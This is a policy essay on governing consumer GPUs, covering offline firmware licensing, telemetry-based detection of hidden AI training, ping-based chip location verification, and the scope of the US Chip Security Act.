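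**Identity.** A chip with a factory-installed key could report its firmware version as well as the identity that a registry needs. This is the least intrusive of the four requirements, and ping-based location verification would need the same key. A manufacturer could probably add the key to its next generation of cards without much extra hardware.

Many measurements could show how much work a GPU has done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists calculations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy use and clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations). Gaming cards already count several of these, but the readings pass through software that the owner controls.

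A more secure meter would need new circuits. Ansari describes a design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 400 million transistors, about 0.4% of the 92 billion in an RTX 5090. The chip has room for them, but every block would be exposed to someone with the right laboratory equipment.

An alternative design puts a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the GPU. It would be easier to protect, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that enclosures make cooling and repairs harder. That is a serious drawback for a home gaming card that draws 575 watts and gathers dust.

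A mandate could also restrict how chips connect. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", in which chips communicate at full speed only with others in an approved group, and an "adjustable cap", in which each chip checks its partners' identities and a regulator can raise or lower how many partners a chip may have. According to Ansari, BIS once asked for comments on limiting communication outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second.

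Such a limit would do almost nothing to stop pooled training, because one gigabyte per second is 8,000 Mbps and Covenant-72B's participants were limited to uploads of 110 Mbps. It could hamper a stockpiler who put gaming cards together in servers. But the RTX 5090 exchanges data with other cards through PCI Express, the same connection games use to load graphics. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to that connection so that people can't use it to get round the limit. The delay might be acceptable in a data centre but would annoy gamers.

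**Licences.** Offline licensing is the strongest of the four measures, and Petrie's is the most detailed plan for doing it with firmware alone. A licence would be a small signed file that names one chip and gives it a number of clock cycles to use. The process has five steps:

1. The chip starts and checks that its firmware is genuine and not an old version.
2. The firmware looks for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, and has a valid signature from the regulator.
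3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence's number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs.
5. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can copy the file onto the computer by hand. Petrie thought Nvidia could build a trial version in three months and a sturdier one in six. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, going by its public documentation.

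Petrie's example licence lasts for 10^15 clock cycles. An RTX 5090 runs at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last:

10^15 ÷ (2.41 × 10^9) ≈ 415,000 seconds, or 4.8 days

That might suit a data centre, where chips run all the time, but gaming PCs are off for much of the day. In the simplest version of Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its licence when it loses power, so someone who switched their PC off every night would use up a licence a day.

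The chip also has to record each used licence where the owner cannot erase it. Petrie suggests using fuses that the chip can blow only once, and estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a card had 100 fuses and used one for each daily licence, it would run out in just over three months.

Longer licences would not solve this, because the card would still lose them when it was switched off. The card would need protected memory that it could rewrite, or it would have to get the regulator's permission over the internet every time it started. In the second case, people without an internet connection could not play their games.

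Petrie's firmware would also cause trouble for home users because it blocks all calculation without a licence. In a PC with no other graphics chip, that could blank the screen the owner needs to request a new licence. The RAND version, which cuts the card to 1% of its performance, would be safer. On an RTX 5090, that is about a trillion calculations per second, which is plenty for a web browser.

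Licensing could stop stolen or smuggled cards, because nobody legitimate would request licences for them. Licensing alone would not stop pooled training, since the participants are registered owners with valid licences. If investigators found the organiser of an illegal run and obtained a list of participants, the regulator could refuse to renew their licences.

A regulator could also limit every card to, say, four hours a day at full speed, which would be enough for most gamers, but a pooled run could compensate by using more cards. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would take 2,550 cards instead of the 425 needed if they ran all day, before allowing for any loss of quality from adding participants.

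### Reaching cards already sold

Owners of existing cards have little reason to install firmware that restricts them. Petrie suggests that the government could require the update by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. The threat of being refused more chips might work on a cloud company that buys thousands a year, but it would matter little to a person who buys one card every four years.

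Nvidia could bundle a firmware update with a new driver. Gamers would install it because new games often need new drivers, but people who train models can stay on an old one, so the update would reach its intended targets last.

Nvidia avoided this problem with the mining limiter, which it said did not apply to cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. In April 2010, Sony tried to remove a feature from consoles that people already owned, with a PlayStation 3 update that took away the ability to run the Linux operating system. Owners could refuse the update but would lose access to online games. Some sued, and Sony eventually agreed to pay $3.75 million.

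The US Air Force was building a supercomputer from about 1,760 of these consoles and did not update them. Its main worry was how to replace any that broke. Someone with a warehouse of gaming cards could also skip firmware updates.

Even if an owner accepted the update, the card might not be trustworthy. Firmware can add a program that signs reports, but the program needs a secret key. If the chip has no protected place to store the key, it has to be kept in ordinary memory, where the owner could copy it and use it to give another machine the same identity. The update also has to prevent the chip from returning to older firmware. Petrie warns that if a company releases a signed version with a security flaw, owners who still have that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

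So a reliable mandate would have to start with new cards. The same replacement formula as for a registry of new cards gives the time needed to reach a share s of all cards:

years = 4.1 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s))

It would take 9.4 years for 90% of the cards in use to be restricted, and 19 years for 99%. Development would take 18 months to four years before that, so a government that decided on a mandate today would reach 90% in about 11 to 13 years, with 20 million unrestricted cards still in use.

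Some cards last much longer than average. Nvidia released game drivers for its GTX 10 series from 2016 until October 2025. A mandate would also make older, unrestricted cards more valuable, so people would probably keep them longer.

### Telling AI training from gaming

Some of these rules would be far less intrusive if the card could distinguish AI training from other uses. It could then run games freely and report or restrict only the training. The mining limiter shows that software can detect a specific calculation for a time, but Ethereum mining always used the same algorithm, while AI training takes many forms.

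The best evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Each second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that every Nvidia GPU since 2016 can provide. The readings include power draw, temperature, memory use and PCI Express traffic, but nothing about the program or its data. The researchers tested nine GPU models, three of them consumer products: a laptop RTX 4050, an RTX 5080 and an RTX 5090.

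They made 1,404 recordings: 867 of AI training, 352 of inference (using a finished model), and 185 of other work or an idle GPU. They used these to build a classifier, a program that labels each 30-second stretch of activity as training or not.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other activity. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model whose recordings they had not used to build it, it made no errors on any of the consumer GPUs. A regulator might therefore not need to collect new data for every card.

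Training is hard to hide because it uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. In training, a model first makes a prediction and then works backwards to calculate its gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Someone could disguise training by slowing it down or mixing it with other work, but would then get less training done.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested ways to disguise training, which earlier research had largely neglected. Over five rounds, they invented disguises and then improved the classifier. In the first round, the original classifier caught as little as 6% of training with some disguises. Once it was given examples of a disguise, it caught every case. In the last round, the people hiding the training knew exactly how the classifier worked, and the improved version caught between 43% and 87% of disguises it had no examples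 of.

The classifier's lowest figure was for disguised fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. People can do this on a single gaming card, so the classifier was weakest where consumer GPUs are most useful. It did best on groups of data-centre GPUs, where it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training.

The study lists no games among its 185 recordings of other work, which is its biggest gap for gaming cards. The recordings include some of scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and 36 of rendering or video processing. Rendering is the closest to gaming, but a game's load changes constantly with what is on the screen. Many games also run small neural networks to sharpen the picture. The error rate for gamers could therefore be higher or lower than 3.06%.

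If it were the same, a two-hour game would contain 240 half-minute stretches and set off about seven false alarms. A registry that took one reading per card per day would get:

false alarms per day = 200,000,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 6.1 million

A pooled run with 1,900 cards would add about 1,880 correct alarms, or one for every 3,300 false ones. Investigators could remove most random errors by waiting until a card showed signs of training for many hours, day after day. This would not help if a popular game resembled training, because the classifier would make the same mistake every evening.

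Many of the correct alarms would also be irrelevant, because students and hobbyists train small models on gaming cards, which no proposal would ban. The classifier can detect training, but it can't distinguish a private project from one small part of an illegal model.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need protected counters, signed messages and a secure monitoring program. Gaming cards lack these, so an owner could send the regulator old readings recorded during a game.

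Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on any trusted readings. A remote computer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes back late if the GPU is busy with something else. They tested several kinds of puzzle, including hashes, matrix multiplication and long chains of calculations that the GPU cannot speed up by working in parallel.

On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, hash puzzles took longer when a small language model was running and longer still with a larger one. The method can therefore show that a GPU is busy without anyone having to trust its owner. A demanding game would also keep a GPU busy, but the paper does not test games or report how often the method would misclassify them as training. Solving puzzles all day would use electricity and could make games stutter.

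Another of their tests requires the GPU to keep a block of random data in its own memory and occasionally solve puzzles that depend on it. If the owner moves the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answers slow down. Because the puzzles are only occasional, this test would disturb games less. It would still take memory from them, and a large game can fill a card's memory just as a model can.

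Monfared and colleagues also identify a GPU's model from the tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic. These errors could expose someone who claimed that an RTX 5050 was an RTX 5090, but a registry could not use them to distinguish one RTX 5090 from another, because every card of the same model produces the same errors.

### The risk of a switch in millions of machines

Offline licensing does not give anyone a button that turns cards off. A card stops because its licence runs out, and no command has to reach it over the internet. That makes it safer than a remote kill switch, but a mistake or an attack could still affect a very large number of people. The possible failures differ in how much harm they would do:

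- **Someone steals the regulator's key.** The thief could issue unlimited licences. The scheme would collapse, but people's computers would keep working. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, so that one stolen key is not enough.
- **Someone steals the manufacturer's firmware key.** The thief could sign firmware that removes the licence check, permanently disables cards or attacks the rest of the computer. This risk exists already, but a mandate would give more people a reason to steal the key.
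- **The licence service goes down.** No theft is necessary. Cards would stop as their licences expired, and a card that needed permission at every start would stop the next time its owner switched it on.

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, stole data and demanded that the company remove the mining limiter. The group then leaked two certificates that Nvidia had once used to sign software, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. They were not the keys to Nvidia's firmware, but the theft shows that even a limit on mining can motivate an attack on a chip company.

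Accidents may be just as likely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. A similar mistake in licensing firmware could affect over 20 times as many machines. Some would be in hospitals, factories and design studios, which also use gaming cards.

Governments would also worry about who controlled the licences. Ansari reports that some researchers have proposed requiring several countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but that nobody has worked out the details. The draft US Chip Security Act avoided requiring kill switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

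Longer licences would reduce the danger from failures. If each one lasted a year, few owners would notice if the licence service went down for a week. But 425 cards could complete a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and Pluralis-8B took only 40 days to train. To interrupt runs like these, a regulator would need licences lasting a few weeks at most, and a long outage could then stop a large share of the world's gaming PCs.

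## Locating a GPU by signal delay

A regulator that licensed or registered GPUs would probably want to know which country each one was in. Owners can give a false address, so the usual proposal is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. Nvidia now requires some of its data-centre customers to run software that works partly this way. Home broadband adds so much delay that the same check often could not show which country a gaming card was in.

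### How the check works

The regulator first sets up trusted servers, often called landmarks, at known locations. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

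Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in straight lines and every router adds delay. The 1,000 km figure assumes fibre for the whole route. Radio and laser signals travel at about 300 km per ms through air or space, so a very cautious regulator would use 1,500 km.

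Signing takes time too, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance estimate. The landmark can't subtract a typical signing time, because a chip that signed faster than that could be further away than calculated. One solution is to time a short exchange and have the chip sign a record of it afterwards.

Landmarks can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only slows signals. Several landmarks can also check the same chip. Each result places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

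A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is far away or that its owner has a bad connection. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS registry plan, makes the same point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the intended buyer.

Knowing a chip's maximum distance from a landmark is often enough to catch smuggling. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 ms, the chip is not in China, even if its exact location is unknown. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats this check as separate from, and easier than, finding a chip anywhere in the world, and recommends adding the capability to chips as soon as possible. The general task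 still has several unsolved problems.

### What home broadband does to the distance

Now suppose the chip is on a gaming card in a Singapore flat, where the home connection adds 20 ms. The reply takes 30 ms, so the maximum distance grows from 1,000 km to 3,000 km. The circle covers about nine times the area and includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou, both about 2,600 km away, so the owner can no longer prove that the card is outside China.

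More landmarks would not solve this. The 20 ms of home delay adds 2,000 km to the radius of every landmark's circle, so a landmark d km from the card has a circle with a radius of at least d + 2,000 km. Any place within 2,000 km of the card is at most d + 2,000 km from that landmark, and is therefore inside the circle. The circles therefore always overlap for at least 2,000 km in every direction from the card. In a data centre whose own network adds only 1 ms, this minimum is 100 km.

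The table adds some plausible home delays to a 10 ms reply. They are round numbers, and real connections vary a lot.

| Connection | Added delay | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | None | 1,000 km |
| Good home fibre | 5 ms | 1,500 km |
| Average home broadband | 20 ms | 3,000 km |
| Low-orbit satellite | 40 ms | 5,000 km |
| High-orbit satellite | 600 ms | 61,000 km |

A high-orbit satellite connection adds so much delay that the card could be anywhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. Someone with such a connection could not use signal delay to prove anything about where their card was.

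How much this matters depends on where the owner lives. Kansas City is more than 9,000 km from China, so a reply that reached a landmark there within 90 ms would rule out China. Most home connections in the mainland United States could probably meet that limit. Berlin is only about 1,600 km from Moscow, so a card owner there whose connection added 20 ms of delay could not rule out Russia. The check would be least useful in Southeast Asia, one of the main regions through which GPUs are smuggled to China.

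### How ping-based checks compare with other methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of locating exported AI chips in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the report in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He discussed an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from a little over ten known schemes.

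The CSET team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They looked at five categories, one of which, geolocation, includes three different techniques:

| Method | What it involves | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts chips to inspectors | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
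| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | The device works out its position from satellites | No |
| Geolocation by network | The chip's network connections indicate where it is | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Landmarks time the chip's replies | Yes |

Every method that failed was too insecure, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. This is a problem for CNAS's plan to have owners mail randomly selected chips to American trade offices, because a mailed chip shows that the owner still has access to it, but not where it normally runs.

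IAPS gives the usual accuracy of GPS as 3 to 100 metres, compared with 50 to 500 metres for methods that use nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi, and 10 to 1,000 km for signal delay. But signal delay is much harder to fake than GPS signals, which people can fake cheaply and which are hard to receive inside a data centre.

To achieve 10 km precision, a regulator usually has to estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of using the maximum that physics allows, and those estimates are easier to falsify. IAPS warns that well-equipped adversaries could still manipulate the results, though it thinks that if there were also a chip registry, doing so on a large scale would be impractical for most groups other than governments.

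The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling how much physical inspections and ping-based checks would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any scenario, though the result could differ under assumptions outside the range that the team tried. This is probably because another ping costs almost nothing once the landmarks exist, whereas every inspection needs a person to travel.

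Feldgoise said that ping-based checks still have serious limitations and that inspections would usefully supplement them, especially for following up suspicious results. His team recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that met all four criteria. He expected location checks to give BIS more leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought no one could know how much smuggling they would deter.

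IAPS estimated that a ping-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure assumes the system runs entirely in software, probably with no new hardware on the chips. Fist and Grunewald's inspections would cost about $11 million a year, so the two estimates are consistent with the CSET simulation. IAPS suggested trying the ping-based system first on chips with a high risk of diversion.

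This is an early estimate, though. IAPS says that deciding where to put the landmarks is not trivial, and that the network would need regular revision as internet traffic changed. The estimate was also for AI chips that can already prove their identity, which gaming cards can't do.

### Trials and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Engineers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s, according to Transformer. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people familiar with Google's operations who said the company already tracks its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security reasons. This is easier for Google than for a regulator, because Google owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network between them. A regulator has to check chips whose owners may not want them checked.

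TechSpot reported that Nvidia had previously said it could not track its products after selling them. In December 2025, however, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

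On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. It will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool is free. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location from server readings and signal delay.

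Nvidia can enforce its monitoring programme because customers want to be official partners. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join the programme to qualify (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*), and a company that refuses could lose its partner status.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was answering questions about whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China, so he had good reason to stress both what Nvidia was doing and how hard the problem was.

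### The dispute over feasibility

The Chip Security Act would make American companies verify the location of advanced chips they export. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that its representatives "never put anything in writing", but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, Newsroom America reports. Lawmakers also said the technology existed when they introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It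 Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Foster wants his bill to pass and the association's members would have to pay for compliance. Foster's account is also hard to check because it rests on conversations that nobody else has described in public. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement. After Nvidia's announcement in November, location checks on data-centre GPUs are hard to call untested. The association still has a point about scale, because 100,000 GPUs are a small share of those Nvidia has sold.

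*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, is also fairly optimistic. It describes GPS, pings and geofencing (limiting what a chip can do outside a set area) as relatively mature methods. But these methods matured in products whose owners mostly wanted them to work, and a check on smugglers has to withstand attempts to defeat it. This is why CSET and IAPS give so much weight to security.

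Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects instead that real-time tracking is "not feasible at scale", and that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. The check would give the same result for a GPU in Singapore whether it was running ordinary services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with links to China.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists separate methods for checking where a chip is, who is using it and for what purpose. Signal delay checks only location, but that is still useful against smuggling because the offence is moving the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of IFP as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips,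 worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A check that showed only which country the chips were in could have exposed that deal.

The objection is much stronger for pooled training, because the cards don't move.

### Checking a gaming card at home

The method's feasibility in data centres depends on several conditions that homes mostly don't meet. The most basic is that the GPU has a signing key. Gaming cards don't have one that outsiders can use for attestation, so software on the PC would have to send the reply. The reply would show where the software was running, but not which card was in the computer or whether it had a card at all. Only new cards could have a suitable key.

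Even a graphics card with a key would need a program on the PC to pass messages between it and the landmark, because the card has no network port. Data-centre GPUs also rely on a host computer, but a single cloud company can install such a program on thousands of servers and keep it running. Millions of individual owners would have to install it on their own PCs, and any of them could remove it. The PC would also have to start each check, because home routers usually block incoming connections.

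The traffic would still be manageable. If each weekly check consisted of ten pings to each of four landmarks, 200 million cards would produce about 13,000 pings per second.

Home internet addresses would not help much to narrow down a card's location. A household normally shares one public address, and some providers put many households behind the same one. A signed reply would still identify the card, but neither the address nor the ping could show which home it was in. Even at IAPS's best precision, a radius of 10 km, the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, which would hold about 1.8 million people at London's average population density. The check could not distinguish 40 cards in 40 homes from 40 cards in one garage, although a treaty like MIRI's would be meant to find the garage.

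Many people also use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server somewhere else. They may want privacy, or their employer may require it. Suppose someone in Berlin uses a VPN server in New York, and a landmark in Frankfurt checks their card. The signal crosses the Atlantic twice in each direction's journey between the two ends of the check as a whole, once on the way out and once on the way back to the card, so it travels about 12,600 km before it reaches Berlin:

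- Frankfurt to New York: about 6,200 km
- New York to Berlin: about 6,400 km

The reply takes the same route, so the round trip takes at least 126 ms and the maximum distance is 12,600 km. The card is about 400 km from Frankfurt, so the result is correct but too loose to be useful. If 10% of owners had a VPN on during a check, 20 million honest people could fail to prove where their cards were. The program could bypass the VPN, but that would reveal the owner's real internet address, which many people use a VPN to hide.

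Home PCs are also off much of the time, so a check at start-up would suit them better than constant contact. The strictest option under the Chip Security Act, as Newsroom America describes it, would work this way, with a GPU signalling its location when it came online. But a ping shows only where a card was at that moment, and a card in a drawer, a shop's storeroom or a PC that is never online sends no ping.

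IAPS suggests that regulators could also watch for a lasting change in a chip's usual reply time, which might mean someone had moved it. It notes that changes to a data centre's connections could have the same effect. Home connections change often, because people switch providers, move house, or replace a cable with Wi-Fi. If one owner in ten did something like this each year, the registry would record about 55,000 changes a day, nearly all of them innocent.

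Finally, nobody has much power to make the owner cooperate. IAPS points out that ping-based verification lets owners make claims about their chips' location that others can verify, but doesn't let anyone track a chip against its owner's will. A gamer who has already paid for a card gains nothing from proving where it is.

Nvidia could add a location check to its driver licence, the one agreement it has with gamers. But refusing updates to people who failed the check would punish those with slow connections or VPNs as well as any smugglers. Support alone would cost $10 million a year if 1% of 200 million owners asked for help once a year and each request cost $5. That is more than ten times what IAPS expected a whole system for AI chips to cost over several years.

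Ping-based checks make more sense for companies that keep gaming cards in servers. Those cards have fast connections, run most of the time, and belong to businesses that will want to buy more. The cards would still need signing keys. Nvidia would also have to decide how to deal with these customers, because its driver licence forbids most of them from using the cards in data centres.

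## The Chip Security Act and its exemption for consumer GPUs

The Chip Security Act, which could soon become American law, would require companies to use location checks to show that the data-centre GPUs they sell abroad have not reached countries such as China. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each GPU is and who uses it, which is the closest any country has come to a legal GPU registry. The first version, from May 2025, covered the most powerful gaming cards too, but later versions exempt them.

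### The May 2025 bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before it was exported, sent from one foreign country to another, or passed to a new user within a foreign country.

Companies with an export licence would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that the wrong user had it, or that someone had tampered with it.

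The part of the bill that resembles a registry is only a few lines long. It allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to verify who owned an exported chip and where it was, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make licence holders supply the information. The bill didn't specify how often to update the record, who could see it or when to delete old entries.

The Commerce Department would have had a year to study stronger controls, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how an illegally acquired chip worked. It would then have had two years to require any suitable ones.

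The bill defined its scope by export category. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and other products that contain them. A chip that its maker doesn't sell for data centres still belongs in 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. The formula is simple:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An RTX 4090 can do about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,290. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 and the RTX 5080 about 3,600. So the bill covered Nvidia's two best gaming cards but not the ones most gamers own. When BIS introduced the threshold in October 2023, Nvidia responded with a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores just over 4,700.

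BIS has an exception that can exempt gaming cards from the usual licence requirement for China, but it would not have exempted them from the bill's duties, which depended on a card's category and not on whether its sale needed a licence. Even an RTX 5090 shipped from an American warehouse to a shop in Berlin would have needed location verification. Nvidia could hardly have added that within 180 days to a card with no signing key. However, the bill required only techniques that were already feasible, which might have allowed the department not to require location verification for such cards.

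The record would have had big gaps for gaming cards. The secretary could have demanded information only from people with a licence or other authorisation, which most sales to allied countries don't need. The department could have listed a gamer in Berlin, but the bill gave it no power to make the shop identify them.

### How the scope narrowed

In July 2025, lawmakers circulated a replacement text, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, Huizenga offered a third version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

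| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the checks must show | Location | Location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Methods | Any that verifies location | Audits, company certifications, pings or others | Audits, company attestations, pings or others |
| High-end gaming cards | In scope | The secretary may leave them out | Outside the definition |
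| Kill switches | Study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips | No duty to require them | No duty to require them |
| Record of location and user | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who must supply information | Licence holders | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chip |

The July draft left the secretary to decide whether to exempt gaming cards. It let the secretary narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres, and stated that nothing in the act directed the secretary to require checks on anything else. The secretary could have included the RTX 4090 by leaving the definition unchanged.

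The June amendment is much firmer. Its definition of a covered chip excludes any product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", and the secretary must keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. BIS would keep its older export powers and might be able to use them to set conditions on gaming cards, but it could not do so under this act.

The limits on kill switches are weaker. The amendment states that it does not direct the secretary to require a feature that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, but it does not forbid the secretary from requiring one. The same wording applies to physical changes to hardware and to chips inside the United States, although the main requirement already excludes American data centres because it covers only exports and transfers abroad.

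A company could also comply without any signal from the chip. Auditors could visit the site and count the chips. An American company or its subsidiary could instead attest that it had accounted for them all, as long as the secretary was satisfied that it kept secure control over their use, repair and disposal. This would be a statement by the company, unlike the attestation that the H100 supports, which is a signed report from the chip.

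The secretary could vary the method by region and company. An American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Sweden, while a little-known reseller in Malaysia might have to install software that answers pings.

Lawmakers widened the power to collect information while narrowing the bill's other powers. The first bill required only licence holders to supply information for the record. The June amendment extends that duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip. A registry of gaming cards would need the same power, because shops hold most of the records of who bought the cards.

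The May 2025 bill required the secretary to make companies report credible signs of diversion. The June amendment lets the secretary decide whether to require reports, but companies could then have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, even without evidence of smuggling. They would first get a reasonable time to repair a faulty check, which matters because broken connections would probably outnumber stolen chips.

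### Deadlines and loopholes

The June amendment sets deadlines for the Commerce Department, all counted from the day the act becomes law. The last column shows when they would fall if the president signed the act on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the best methods and their costs | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
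| Final rules, with checks on exported chips | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of improvements, then one a year for three years | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Any compulsory improvements from the first study | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

The department would have only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to collect comments and make revisions. That may be enough if most companies can use audits or software they already have. Building stronger protection into the chips would take much longer.

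The checks would apply to new chips before export, but to chips already in foreign data centres only if they changed hands. The amendment doesn't require new hardware, so the owners of many older chips could comply by installing software.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticised the version that a House committee had approved in March 2026. Rehman, who has no legal background, mainly objected that the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is developing and that the audits need only be "periodic". Smugglers can prepare for announced visits, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes come at short notice. The deadlines are only upper limits, though, so the department could move faster.

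A recent court case gives the point about audits some support. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels might have believed that nothing was missing, but a dummy server could not have signed a reply to a ping. If the Commerce Department accepts audits from buyers it has reason to distrust, it will probably need inspectors to test the chips as well as count them.

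The June amendment also requires the checks only as far as they fit the recommendations that the secretary sends to Congress, whereas the committee's text required them "to the maximum extent practicable". A secretary who disliked the policy could weaken the checks by recommending very little. The secretary could also waive the requirements after finding that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, harmed national security and left foreign competitors with too large an advantage. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

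### What the exemption lets through

The exemption depends on how a company designs or markets a product, not on what the chip can do. Nvidia uses the same GPU design, GB202, in the RTX 5090 and in the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with three times as much memory. It sells the RTX PRO 6000 in server and desktop workstation editions, both with the same chip and 96 gigabytes of memory. The server edition would need location checks abroad, but the workstation edition would probably be exempt.

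The exemption applies regardless of how the cards are actually used. A company outside the United States could fill a data centre with RTX 5090s without having to provide the Commerce Department with location checks under the act. It would be breaching Nvidia's driver licence, but Nvidia would have to enforce that itself. A dealer who advertised rebuilt gaming cards for servers might bring them within the act by marketing them for data centres. However, the workshops that do this are in China, where American officials can't inspect them.

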